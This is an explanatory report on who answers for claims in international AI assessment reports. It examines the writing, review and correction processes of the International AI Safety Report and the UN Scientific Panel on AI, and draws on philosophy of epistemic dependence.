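# Who answers for international AI safety reports: section writers, chapter leads, chairs and expert reviewers

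## What an assessment report is, and what it means to answer for one

An assessment report is a document in which appointed experts judge what the existing research on a subject shows. Governments ask for one when a question affects policy and the research is too extensive or too technical for officials to sort through. Climate scientists have written assessment reports since 1990, and AI researchers began in 2024. No one person is expert in all the fields a report covers, so it takes dozens of authors, and none of them can check the whole text.

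An evaluation report, by contrast, gives the results of tests on particular AI systems, and its writers work for the developer, a government institute or an outside evaluator. For example, a company might test a new model before release to see whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon, then publish its methods and scores. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is an assessment report, which a team under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote on a mandate from the 2023 AI Safety Summit. It summarizes several companies' testing in one sentence: the companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards, after pre-deployment testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

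Errors can enter in the test or in the assessment. If a company ran its test badly, the assessment authors may repeat a false result even though they read it correctly. Even when the test is sound, an author in a hurry may shorten "could not rule out" to "found", which the evaluator never claimed. The evaluator answers for the test, while the assessment author answers for choosing it over others, reporting it fairly and deciding how much weight to give it alongside the other evidence.

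### From mandate to publication

Assessments differ in detail but follow much the same order of work. A sponsor, usually a group of governments, first sets the mandate by deciding that there will be a report and what question it should address. Scoping then turns the mandate into an outline of chapters. At this stage, the sponsor and the Chair (who leads the whole report) decide what to leave out. Section writers who join later can hardly answer for gaps already in the outline.

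In climate assessment, governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau picks from the nominees, weighing expertise and range of views along with region, gender and previous experience. A Chair may also recruit a team directly. Either way, everyone later in the process relies on the selector's judgement of the authors' competence.

Each section writer drafts one part of a chapter. She reads the literature, decides which studies to cite and chooses how strongly to word a finding. An outside contributor sometimes supplies data or a graph. Most factual claims start at this stage. A chapter lead (a "coordinating lead author" in climate assessment) assembles the sections, cuts them to length and settles the text where the writers disagree. *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, Miller and Freiman's survey of the philosophical literature, cites the finding that research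 teams spanning several fields similarly tend to have one leader who is responsible for integrating the work.

The draft next goes to expert review, in which specialists who did not write it send written comments. Governments, companies and civil society groups may comment too. Reviewers can object to a sentence but cannot change it. The authors usually decide which comments to accept. In an independent review, someone other than the authors chooses the reviewers and judges whether the authors answered their comments. In climate assessments, review editors do part of this job.

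After the review, the section writers and chapter leads revise their text, and the Chair decides any disagreements between chapters that they cannot settle. The summary, which is all that many readers will see, comes last or nearly last. Its drafters, typically the Chair and a few leads, condense chapters that already condense their sections, and the sponsor may reserve a say over the wording. Finally, the Chair approves the content and a secretariat, the staff who run the process, publishes it. The secretariat holds the file from then on, so a section writer who spots her own mistake a month later has to ask someone else to fix it.

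### Three duties that can fall to different people

Accountability here means the duty to explain a claim when asked, to correct it if it is wrong, and to bear the consequences. The sole author of a journal article has all three duties, but in an assessment different people can hold them.

Suppose a section writer states that tests show AI models substantially help novices with laboratory work, and a reader objects that the participants in the main test had biology degrees. Only the section writer can explain the claim, because she knows which studies she read, what she meant by "novice" and whether she had noticed the degrees. But she can't correct the report, since she never had permission to change the published file and her contract may have ended. The Chair can order a correction within the hour, but won't know whether the reader is right until the section writer replies.

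It is harder to say who bears the consequences of a mistake. Newspapers print the Chair's name, while the section writer's appears in a list of thirty, so the person who made the mistake may escape public embarrassment. Arguably, this is as it should be. Writing about scientific fraud in *Epistemic Trust*, Ratti (2018) holds that senior co-authors who blindly trusted a dishonest colleague are responsible for what he did, even where nobody could charge them with misconduct. He holds them responsible because their trust was blind, which leaves open what responsibility they would bear if they had made a serious effort to check.

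Bengio and colleagues state that their Chair has "ultimate responsibility". That clearly includes correcting errors and probably includes bearing their consequences, but it cannot make the Chair able to explain every line.

### Hardwig's argument

The philosopher John Hardwig gave the best-known argument that a person can reasonably sign a text full of claims they could not establish themselves. His subject was epistemic dependence, which means having to believe something because someone else has the evidence and the believer cannot check it.

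Suppose A has evidence for a proposition and B has none, but B has good reasons to believe that A has looked into the matter properly. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) holds that B then has good reasons to believe the proposition too, even if B could not follow A's evidence. He argues that denying this would lead to the absurd conclusion that people become less rational as their society learns more, because each of them holds more beliefs that they cannot personally support.

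B's reasons, though, are reasons to think that A knows what he is talking about, and they add nothing to the case for the proposition itself. Any chain of such appeals must therefore end with somebody who has the evidence. So thirty names on a cover do not make a claim thirty times more reliable. If one section writer read the studies and the other twenty-nine people relied on her, the claim rests on one person's reading.

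Hardwig then shows that experts are in the same position towards each other. His example is a physics paper with 99 authors on the production of short-lived "charmed" particles at the Stanford Linear Accelerator. William Bugg, a co-author, told him how the team did the work. Making the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and roughly 50 physicists spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five geographic groups then went through more than two million pictures and measured some 300,000 events to isolate 47 that mattered. One group of 40 physicists and technicians, which handled about a third of the data, needed some 60 person-years. A few people drafted the article and the team met to argue over the analysis, but many of the authors would still not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the article. One person would have lacked the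 expertise as well as the time to do all the work. The authors were all experimentalists, so none of them could have made the revisions to theory that the result might call for, and neither they nor the theorists could have built the equipment.

From this Hardwig draws a general pattern, a chain of five people from A to E. An invented case puts it in terms of an assessment:

- An evaluator knows from her own tests that a model answers hard laboratory questions well.
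- A security researcher knows from his own attempts that users can get past the model's safeguards.
- A section writer knows that the evaluator has her result, and knows from her own field that answers of that quality would take a novice further.
- The chapter lead knows what the section writer and the security researcher have found, and concludes that the model raises the risk of misuse.
- The Chair knows that the chapter lead knows this.

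Does the Chair, or anybody, know that the model raises the risk? Hardwig thinks we must say that somebody does, or give up calling most of modern science knowledge. In 1985 he let the reader choose between two options. Either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence, or the knower is the group, whose members may say "we know" but not "I know". De Ridder (2014), in *Epistemic dependence and collective scientific knowledge*, defends a version of group knowledge: where scientists depend on one another strongly enough, only a collective can meet the requirement that knowledge be justified. This is an attractive account of a 99-author experiment, but it is less help to the reader with the complaint about biology degrees, because some member of the group has to reply and has to know which other member to ask.

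Hardwig went on to ask in 1991 what B's confidence in A should rest on. His answer, as Rolin describes it in *Trust in Science* (2020), is A's character. A must be honest, competent in the field, conscientious, and able to judge the limits of his own knowledge. The last quality is easy to overlook, but an honest and well-read section writer can do a good deal of damage if she does not notice that she has strayed outside her field.

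### Do authors have to trust each other?

Several philosophers think Hardwig exaggerates how blind this dependence is. The main objection, which Miller and Freiman attribute to Jonathan Adler, Elizabeth Fricker and Alvin Goldman, is that people who rely on testimony normally have plenty of indirect evidence. They hear the same report from several sources, they can see whether an informant is sincere and competent, and they can check how often an expert's past predictions came true. Such evidence may be enough for knowledge, in which case nobody needs to know anything vicariously.

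Boaz Miller's reply compares two cases in which a scientist relies on a colleague. In the first, the colleague's evidence is sound, and in the second it has a flaw that she cannot see. Miller argues from scientific practice that the second case is common, since researchers often announce discoveries on defective evidence. The scientist gains knowledge only in the first case. Her indirect evidence, which is what she knows about the colleague, is the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in the colleague's own evidence.

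The reply seems right that a good track record does not make a flawed study sound. But the objection still helps show what a chapter lead could fairly have to explain. Even if she cannot defend a claim about pathogens, she can be expected to say why she relied on the person who wrote it, and whether the sources that agreed with him had done separate tests or had all drawn on the same one.

Another objection is that character need not matter, because good institutions reward honesty. In a model that Miller and Freiman credit to Michel Blais, researchers play a repeated game, rewarding reliable colleagues and punishing unreliable ones, and reliability prevails. Karen Frost-Arnold replies that some exchanges happen only once, that some researchers never learn that a colleague has misled them, and that junior researchers cannot retaliate. A team that comes together for a single edition of a report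 fits her description fairly well. Rolin also cites Frost-Arnold's point that peer reviewers do not audit every stage of the research, and quotes Hardwig: "There are no 'people-proof' institutions." Rolin's view, that evidence about character and evidence about institutions supplement each other, is the most plausible of these.

More recently, Machery (2025) argues in *Science Without Trust* that scientists can do without trust and rely on one another instead. In his terms, to trust a colleague is to proceed as if she has good reasons for what she reports. To rely on her is to proceed as if she is able to have good reasons and is trying to have them. A baseball manager relies on his best hitters in this sense when he puts them in the line-up, although they miss more often than they hit and he would be foolish to bet on any one swing. Machery has in mind people like the senior researcher who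 stopped looking at a junior colleague's raw data once the results became exciting, and later learned that he had made them up. Machery says she can keep collaborating as long as she chooses collaborators based on real signs of competence and good intentions.

A scientist in a laboratory can rely on a colleague's result, acting on it while suspending judgement about whether it is true. It is harder to see how this would work for an assessment, whose writers are supposed to tell governments what the research shows. Someone who merely relies on a colleague believes only that what he says *might* be true. Unless the writers hedge the sentence to match, they claim more than reliance can support.

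### Opaque and translucent dependence

How much scientists can check of each other's work varies a great deal. *Opaque and Translucent Epistemic Dependence in Collaborative Scientific Practice* (Wagenknecht, 2014) calls a scientist's dependence on a colleague opaque if she lacks the expertise to do his part of the work herself and to assess it in depth, and translucent if she has that expertise. Many real cases fall between the two.

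Jebeile (2018), in *Collaborative Practice, Epistemic Dependence and Opacity*, explains that even a researcher with the relevant expertise has only a translucent view of her colleague's work, because she did not do it herself. She can judge the claim, and the material results if she gets to see them, but she has to assume that he ran the experiment correctly. Under opaque dependence, she can rely only on his honesty and skill.

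A Chair with a background in machine learning signs both a section about how developers train models, which he can partly judge for himself (translucent dependence), and one about pathogens, which he has to take on trust (opaque dependence). A chapter lead may be in the same position with two sections of one chapter.

In Jebeile's own example of opacity, data from the Herschel space telescope passed through an operations centre, a science centre and separate teams for each instrument before astronomers drew conclusions. A scientist who cannot assess what she receives will build on any error in it and pass it on, and a project with a fixed end date leaves little time to go back and correct it. Assessment reports are also produced in stages to a deadline, often the date of a summit.

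In fieldwork that Miller and Freiman describe, Wagenknecht watched researchers question their collaborators and judge them by how well they explained themselves. The researchers also relied on outward signs of uncertain value, such as a prestigious institution or journal. Questioning is more useful for an assessment because it can expose a weak claim while the text can still be changed, even if the chapter lead could not have written the section herself. A chapter lead who could have judged a claim but did not check it is partly responsible if it is wrong. If she could not have judged it, she can fairly be faulted only for choosing the wrong writer or failing to question him.

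When a claim in an assessment report proves wrong, who should answer for it: the person who wrote it, who assembled the chapter, who signed the report, or who reviewed the draft and let the claim pass?

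## How the International AI Safety Report is written and reviewed

The governments at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, agreed to back a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Britain, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it. The organisers first called it the "State of the Science" report, then the *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, according to the news item *30 countries to contribute to international scientific report on advanced AI safety*. The first full edition appeared as the *International AI Safety Report*.

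The team published an interim version in May 2024, in time for the second summit, in Seoul, and the full edition on 29 January 2025, shortly before the third, in Paris. Bengio (2025) presented the full edition, *International AI Safety Report*, as the work of 96 experts. After the writers stopped work on 5 December 2024, OpenAI announced striking test results for a new model, o3, so Bengio added a note about them at the front.

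The team began to issue "Key Updates", shorter reports on a few subjects, evidently because one report a year was too slow. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covered new capabilities and their implications for several risks. It appeared on 15 October 2025, and an update on safeguards and risk management followed on 25 November (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025).

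The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, ahead of a summit in India. It has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to the think tank BISI's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This edition was still current in September 2026, when the Kenyan newspaper The Standard covered its presentation at Daystar University in *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*. No third edition appears to have been announced.

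Britain still runs the secretariat, which it agreed with the other countries to provide until they found "a suitable long-term international home", according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Its staff are currently split between the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests AI models, and Mila, the AI institute in Quebec that Bengio founded.

### The published rules

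The Chair's authority comes from a 33-paragraph UK government document, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, published on 1 February 2024. The Chair makes the final decision on the report's scope, who is in the writing group and the content, "including wording in the final version". He also appoints the senior advisers.

An Expert Advisory Panel advises the Chair. The rules provided for 31 representatives of those present at Bletchley, apparently 30 countries and the EU, and one United Nations nominee. The OECD later gained a seat. The panel must meet at least twice while a report is being prepared, with the Chair presiding. It also comments on drafts, and the secretariat collates these comments and coordinates the resulting edits.

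If the panel cannot agree, the Chair decides. Members then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix, even if they drafted none of the report. Section writers do not have this right under the rules. If the Chair overrules a writer on her own paragraph, she has to accept his wording or ask him to remove her name.

Under the rules, the secretariat will publish the writers' names, and the writers will "assume shared credit as contributors to the Report", but the Chair alone is responsible for it.

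It is not clear whether these rules still apply. They cover only the two versions of the first report, and their drafters said they should be reviewed and updated before any further edition. The UK government web page that hosts them, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), has a change log that runs to July 2025 and records only a new list of panel members. The 2026 edition seems to follow the rules in practice, and its disclaimer repeats their sentence on the Chair's responsibility almost word for word.

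### Who wrote the 2026 edition

Bengio and colleagues list by role everyone who worked on the second edition. The table compares their list with the one in the January 2025 report.

| Role | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | 1 |
| Leads of the whole text | 1 scientific lead, 1 lead writer | 2 lead writers |
| Chapter leads | none | 3 |
| Core writers | none | 4 |
| Writing group | 28 | 24 |
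| Advisers to the Chair | none | 2, for the planning phase |
| Senior advisers | 32 | 24 |
| Advisory panel | 33 nominees: 30 countries, EU, OECD, UN | 32 nominees: 29 countries, EU, OECD, UN |
| Secretariat | 10 staff | 14 staff |

The main change from 2025 is the addition of chapter leads. In 2025 only two people stood between the Chair and 28 writers, and they are unlikely to have looked closely at every section. Having three chapter leads for three chapters is more manageable, though the list does not show who led which. The United States is the country missing from the 2026 panel. Its 2025 nominee came from the Department of Commerce.

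Many of the people changed as well as the roles. Sören Mindermann, the scientific lead in 2025, and Daniel Privitera, the lead writer, helped plan the second edition and then became consultants to it. Of the 28 members of the first writing group, 13 also wrote for the second edition. So if a reader questions a sentence in the January 2025 edition, there is about an even chance that its writer has left the team.

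According to the table, 34 people wrote the 2026 edition, including the Chair. Bengio and colleagues describe a writing team of over 30 with "guidance from over 100 independent experts". But in its press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report described the report as "authored by" over 100 experts, and BISI repeated the phrase.

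The figure of 96 experts for the first edition likewise matches the number of names in the table's 2025 column, excluding the secretariat. Only 31 of those people were writers or leads, and the rest advised. The catalogue entry for the second edition, Bengio (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*, lists 92 authors including Bengio, and the 2026 column also adds up to 92. If these are the same people, the listed authors include the panel's nominees, who according to the report gave "technical feedback only".

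None of this is dishonest, and the advisers no doubt earned a mention. But a minister who hears that a hundred experts wrote the report will probably assume that all of them endorse each finding, when most may never have examined it.

### How the review works

The review has two rounds. In the first, specialists from outside the team read early drafts. They are probably the 71 "informal reviewers" whom Bengio and colleagues thank by name, among them the economist David Autor and the AI policy researcher Helen Toner. At least three of these reviewers had been writers on the first edition. The first round is the best time to catch a misread study, because the section writer still has time to reread the source and rewrite the passage.

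The team then combines the chapters into one draft, which goes to the advisory panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society. About 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies reviewed the 2026 draft, up from 19 and 14 the year before.

The writers, chapter leads, lead writers and Chair consider the reviewers' comments and incorporate them "where appropriate", which they judge for themselves. Nobody from outside checks whether they answered an objection or ignored it. In climate assessment, review editors do this.

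The review is only partly independent. Governments choose the panel, so the writers cannot pick its members. But the Chair appoints the senior advisers, who then review the Chair's text. Five of the civil society reviewers also employ members of the writing team: SaferAI, the Carnegie Endowment, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Alan Turing Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Some overlap is hard to avoid in such a small field, and the employee who reviewed a section may not be the one who wrote it. Still, these reviewers are less likely to question assumptions they share with the writers.

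Besides reviewing the report, panel members "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries", according to the UK government's official list of members, *International AI Safety Report*. The two roles are an awkward combination. Several members are also civil servants, and the British nominee in January 2025 was the chief scientific adviser of the department that published the report.

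The Key Updates may get lighter outside review. In the October update, Bengio and colleagues thank five people for comments and list no civil society or industry reviewers, though they list the panel and senior advisers as contributors. Shortening the review is reasonable if it gets an update out quickly, but readers should perhaps give a Key Update somewhat less weight than a full edition.

### Developers as reviewers

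The industry reviewers of the 2026 draft included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies make the systems that the report assesses, and much of the text is about their conduct. For example, the writers had to decide how to describe the companies' tests of whether their systems could help with biological weapons, and how much weight to give the safety frameworks that 12 companies published or updated in 2025.

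Asking developers to review the report reduces factual errors, because a developer knows how it ran its own test. The developer can tell the writers that they have confused two versions of a model, which an outside specialist might never notice.

The danger is that a company could persuade a section writer to soften her wording. It could plausibly argue that "could not rule out" is too alarming for a test with a dozen participants, and a writer with no access to the data would find it difficult to disagree because she depends on the company for the evidence. The natural safeguard is to let outsiders see the exchange, but neither the 2024 rules nor the 2026 report's account of the process provides for that.

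The UK government says of the first edition that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". It presumably means that no company or ministry could dictate the text. That fits the rules, which give the Chair the final say, and Bengio writes that Britain agreed to the scientists' "complete independence". Reviewers from industry and civil society did influence the report. Bengio thanks them in his foreword to that edition for feedback that made it more comprehensive, and the government praises the "valuable input" of industry leaders.

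The British government still has close ties to the report. It holds the copyright, and the report has a number in a government department's research series. A week after the interim report appeared, the UK AI Security Institute, then the AI Safety Institute, listed it as "Product 3" on the same page as the institute's own software for testing AI models. The institute that houses most of the secretariat therefore also does the kind of testing that the writers have to assess. There is no sign that this has affected the text, but it is another reason to publish the review comments.

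### Who wrote a section, and who would correct it

According to the 2026 report, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. A reader who counted only 11 would first have to find out who wrote that section, but neither the list of contributors nor the table of contents matches people to sections. She could guess from the writers' specialities, but several of them work on risk management.

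Other institutions' websites can add to the confusion about who is responsible for the report. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, lists the entire report as Singer and Munga (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Scott Singer was one of the 24 people in the writing group, and Jane Munga was a senior adviser. Carnegie understandably wants to credit its own staff, but a reader who relied on this listing would send nearly every question about the report to the wrong people.

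Next she might ask whether a reviewer had already raised the point. The reviewers' names are public, and some governments add more detail. The Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* names the country's panel member and the four Australian organisations that contributed. One of the 2024 principles is that the process should be "open and publicly known", and the team has kept to it in the sense that anybody can find out who reviewed the draft. But the reviewers' comments and the writers' replies, which would be far more useful to her, are not public.

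The front matter of the January 2025 report listed the secretariat as the contact for questions and the scientific lead, a named researcher, as an additional contact for questions about the content. The second edition has no scientific lead and gives only the secretariat's address. The staff there would have to work out which of 34 writers to ask, and the reader couldn't tell whether they had done so.

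The 2024 rules contain no procedure for handling errors found after publication. They do not specify who receives a complaint, who rules on it, how quickly, or how readers who have already downloaded the file would learn of a change. The UK government kept a log of updates on its page for the first edition, and the only update shown, from February 2025, is the addition of translations. The government has since withdrawn the page and sends readers to the report's own website. The catalogue entry for the second edition still shows version 1.

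The Office of the Chair handled changes to the press release better. Two days after issuing it, the office reissued it with a notice that it had changed and a line at the end listing the changes, a new link and an extra quotation. Newswires routinely do this for their clients. The same two lines would be enough for an error in the report.

The closest thing to a correction so far is Bengio's note on o3. He told readers of the risk assessments to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the experts wrote them, and admitted that he was among those who had until recently thought one of the results was out of reach. This is an admirably direct way to handle an outdated claim, and the Key Updates serve a similar purpose. But an outdated claim is easier to deal with than one that was false when published, because nobody has to admit a mistake. If the original figure was wrong, an update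 that only gives the new one may leave readers unaware of the error.

### What the disclaimer leaves open

According to the first edition's disclaimer, the Chair has "ultimate responsibility" for the report, but the report "does not represent the views of the Chair", of any particular contributor, or of any government that supported it. By February 2026 the team had softened the wording to "does not necessarily represent". This is an improvement, since a Chair with the final say on the text presumably agrees with much of it.

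Such a disclaimer is sensible because nominees from China, Ukraine, Saudi Arabia and (until 2026) the United States would hardly have agreed to join the panel if the text might bind their governments. It also leaves Bengio free to speak for himself. In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he argued as a researcher, and explicitly not as Chair, that an international agreement on AI is in countries' rational interest. He could not have argued this in the report, which makes no policy recommendations.

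The Chair also told Transformer that the use of AI to build monopolies or hold on to political power gets too little attention. The first edition had a section on market concentration, but the second has no section under that heading. His priorities seem to differ a little from the report's emphasis here, as the disclaimer allows.

A person can be responsible for a text without agreeing with it. A newspaper editor, for example, is responsible for an opinion column she thinks is mistaken, but the column has a named writer who holds the opinion and can defend it. The report's disclaimer covers the Chair and everyone in the writing and advisory groups, so nobody is on record as believing any particular sentence.

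The disclaimer and the rules deal best with the third duty of accountability, bearing the consequences. The Chair has "ultimate responsibility" and his name is on the foreword, so if the report is badly wrong, his reputation suffers first. It is unclear whether the lead writers and chapter leads would share these consequences. Bengio and colleagues say that the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content, and people who decide something together would normally share responsibility for it.

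Responsibility for corrections implicitly falls to the Chair, Bengio, who had the final say over the wording and presumably kept it after publication. But the rules cover the text only up to its final version, and they were written for an earlier edition. If Bengio stepped down, it is unclear whether he or his successor would have to correct the 2026 edition. The secretariat could change the file without either of them, but it has no authority over the content.

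Nobody has a duty to explain a claim. The Chair can find out who wrote a passage and ask about it, but no document requires the writer to reply. A private list of who drafted and who approved each section would solve most of the problem, and the team surely has one in some form. Publishing it would solve the rest, although some writers might then refuse to work on contentious subjects such as loss of control.

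### How the text records disagreement

Under the rules, the authors should say where experts agree and explain where and why the "wider expert community" does not. For example, the October 2025 update came soon after several AI models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in it Bengio and colleagues report a debate over whether such results show "genuine reasoning".

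The International AI Safety Report gives the sceptics' evidence in some detail. In one study, models failed on problems above a certain complexity even with enough computing power to solve them, which suggests they had been matching patterns. Another found that scores could fall by as much as 65% when the questions were reworded. Other research found that models sometimes reached correct answers through faulty logic. The report leaves open whether these flaws will limit the models' practical use, and explains in a footnote that it uses "reasoning" only to describe the models' observable behaviour.

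The passage on reasoning is useful to a policymaker, who learns that the medals are real and why some researchers are unimpressed, but not what the report's authors think. They may all side with the sceptics, or the section writer may while the Chair does not. The passage records a dispute in the literature, which is all the rules require. Contributors to the first edition said that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", but not which questions or who took which side. The only formal place to record a dispute among the authors themselves is the panel members' footnote.

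In the 2026 summary, Bengio and colleagues write that AI progress by 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, perhaps because of shortages of data or energy; continue at its current rate; or accelerate dramatically, perhaps because AI systems speed up AI research. All the experts can sign this partly because almost nothing that happens by 2030 could prove it wrong, but that would also make it hard to hold anyone accountable for it. The second edition also draws on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute for more specific scenarios and forecasts, which could be proved wrong.

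### Criticism of its scope, authors and sources

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) published an early outside assessment of the project in August 2024, three months after the interim report. It credited the British-led team with doing "a great deal in a short time", but wanted the project to include more of the world and draw on a wider range of sources. The assessment has many authors and carries a disclaimer much like Bengio's, that authorship does not imply agreement with every point.

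The team does not seem to have replied to the paper directly, though later editions address parts of it. The reviewers of the 2026 draft included the African Centre for Technology Studies, AI Safety Asia, the Indian trade body NASSCOM and the Rwandan company Digital Umuganda, none of which had reviewed the first edition. But nearly all of the 34 writers work for organisations in Europe or North America, with Concordia AI, in Beijing, the clear exception. People elsewhere mostly take part as panel members, advisers and reviewers.

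The rules accept high-quality work that has not been peer reviewed, on the grounds that the field moves too fast to wait for review. The report can therefore use many sources that a stricter assessment would exclude, including companies' reports on their own models. It also depends more on the section writer's judgement, because no journal has checked these studies before her.

The report's scope has narrowed since Carnegie's paper. The first edition had sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, and the gap in AI research between countries. The second drops them to focus on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio says careful analysis is most useful there because uncertainty is highest, and that others cover the rest, notably the UN's scientific panel on AI. He says he made the change after "extensive consultation".

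The rules give the Chair the final decision on scope. Readers who care most about bias may find this unsatisfying, but they know whom to complain to. The Chair also co-chairs the UN panel, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), so he is in a good position to see that the panel picks up what his report has dropped.

The commentator Peter Kahl objects to this accumulation of roles in *One Expert, Many Seats* (2026). He reports that in April 2025 the British government gave notice of a £720,000 contract for Mila, without competition, and that its first reason was "the unique relationship with Yoshua Bengio as chair of the Report". Kahl adds that Bengio joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research funding programme, and leads a project that the programme funds. He argues that each role might be properly governed on its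 own, but that nobody has shown that anyone checks how the roles fit together.

The government has given two answers on the subject in the House of Lords. Kahl was not satisfied with them and writes that they "show where the public record stops". His complaint is about oversight and gives no reason to doubt any particular finding in the report. It matters more than it would in a project with several chairs, because so much depends on one person's final say. The 2024 rules require reports to be transparent about "the interests of those contributing", but the 2026 contributor list gives only each writer's affiliation. Bengio's entry includes Mila and LawZero, the organisation whose project the programme funds, but only readers who already knew about the contract and the grant would see why either affiliation might matter.

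## The UN Scientific Panel on AI and its preliminary report

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and the Panel released its first assessment, a "preliminary report", on 1 July 2026. The Panel's 40 members are jointly responsible for what they publish. One of them is Yoshua Bengio, who alone is responsible for the International AI Safety Report.

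The High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group that advised the UN Secretary-General in 2023 and 2024, proposed a scientific panel to assess the evidence and a forum where governments could discuss it. The General Assembly created both in resolution 79/325, which it adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. The forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, was scheduled to hold its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, which gave the Panel a deadline before its members were appointed.

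### What the resolution settles and what it leaves open

According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, the Panel must write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and present it at the Global Dialogue. It may also issue shorter thematic briefs, form working groups and consult outside experts informally. In its reports, the Panel should help policymakers without telling them which policy to choose, and it cannot cover military uses of AI.

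The UN invited applications in the autumn of 2025 and received more than 2,600 from over 140 countries. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, proposed 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No country may have more than two members. The selectors looked for expertise first, then for a balance of disciplines, regions and sexes, and gave "due consideration" to candidates whom governments had nominated. The FAQ does not identify the people who read the applications. Only about one applicant in 65 got a place, so whoever drew up the shortlist had much influence over which subjects the Panel would be competent to assess.

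Panel members serve for three years, so the members who wrote the 2026 report should still be in office if someone finds a mistake in it a year later. This is a modest advantage over the International AI Safety Report, which lost more than half of its first writing group between editions.

Panel members must disclose any potential financial, professional or personal conflict of interest. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) identified one member as a senior director at Google DeepMind and another as a principal research scientist at a Microsoft laboratory. The FAQ does not explain who receives the disclosures, whether the public may see them, or when a member must stay out of a discussion.

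The resolution is even vaguer about how the Panel should work. Oweke attributes this to "political expediency" in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. His bloc wanted governments to have a larger part in nominating experts and a loose link to the Panel, through which they could give it guidance on administration and governance. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a resolution without them.

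In two older UN scientific bodies, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of all member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest, on how experts prepare and approve a report, and on who decides what. The AI Panel has no plenary. According to Oweke, its two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must write the rules themselves and then apply them. This gives the scientists plenty of freedom, but it also means that the Panel's leaders set the standards for how they run it.

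### Three months of work

The members held their first meeting on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. Over the next three months they held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, according to a note at the end of their report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The report has about 60 pages and 386 references, and covers seven broad subjects ranging from the science of AI to farming, human rights and child safety.

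Three staff of the United Nations University, a UN research institution, helped the members with the drafting. They answer to the Panel on the content and language of the text, and to the university only on administrative matters. This arrangement is sensible because it puts the drafters under the people responsible for the text. If a drafter trims the caveats from a sentence, a member can restore them without asking a UN manager. The drafters do have to share their work with the rest of the secretariat.

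Nine rapporteurs also worked on the report. Seven came from UNESCO, the UN human rights office and the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The rule about answering to the Panel covers only the drafting staff, and the staff list has no description of what the rapporteurs did. A rapporteur normally takes notes of a discussion and summarises it, which does no harm as long as the members read the summary closely.

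The rapporteurs' role matters because the Panel sometimes has to assess things in which the UN has an interest. In the chapter on governance, the members call a UN-based platform for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists "one promising option". According to Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, the Panel also proposed a Global AI Fund that the UN would facilitate. The members may have reached both views by themselves, and they may be right. But a reader cannot tell whether the sentence about the platform came from an independent scientist or from an official who would like the UN to host it.

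The report shows small signs of hurry. At least ten works appear twice in the reference list, including the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, probably because several people compiled their own lists and nobody had time to merge them. Two papers about African languages in healthcare have different authors and titles but the same web address, so at least one entry must be wrong, though the error may be only a bad link. The Panel cites both papers, along with four others, to support a passage on translation errors and other faults that can affect diagnosis and treatment.

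Suppose a doctor in Addis Ababa notices this and wants to know which paper the Panel meant. The front of the report lists each member's name and country, but not their employer or the chapters they worked on. The address on the copyright page is for questions about rights and licences. She could write to the secretariat, which would have to work out which of the 40 members, three drafters or nine rapporteurs to ask.

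### Whether anyone outside reviewed the report

Outside experts probably did not review the report in any organised way. The Panel's account of its process mentions only its own meetings. In the closing pages, the Panel thanks the donors and lists the secretariat but names no outside reviewers, whereas Bengio's team thanked its informal reviewers by name. The Panel also calls the report a "foundation for wider consultation with external experts", which suggests that the consultation had not yet happened. Some members may well have shown passages to colleagues, since the resolution allows them to consult informally.

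The findings are not subject to UN review or approval either, according to the Panel's FAQ. This protects the members from political pressure, but it also removes readers who might have noticed a mistake.

The panel's 40 members could review one another's work, and 40 people who meet several times a week will catch a lot of mistakes. This works less well on subjects that only one or two members know, and a panel that covers everything from crop yields to chatbots for children must have many of those. Members who share a deadline are also likely to let a doubtful sentence pass if arguing about it would delay the chapter.

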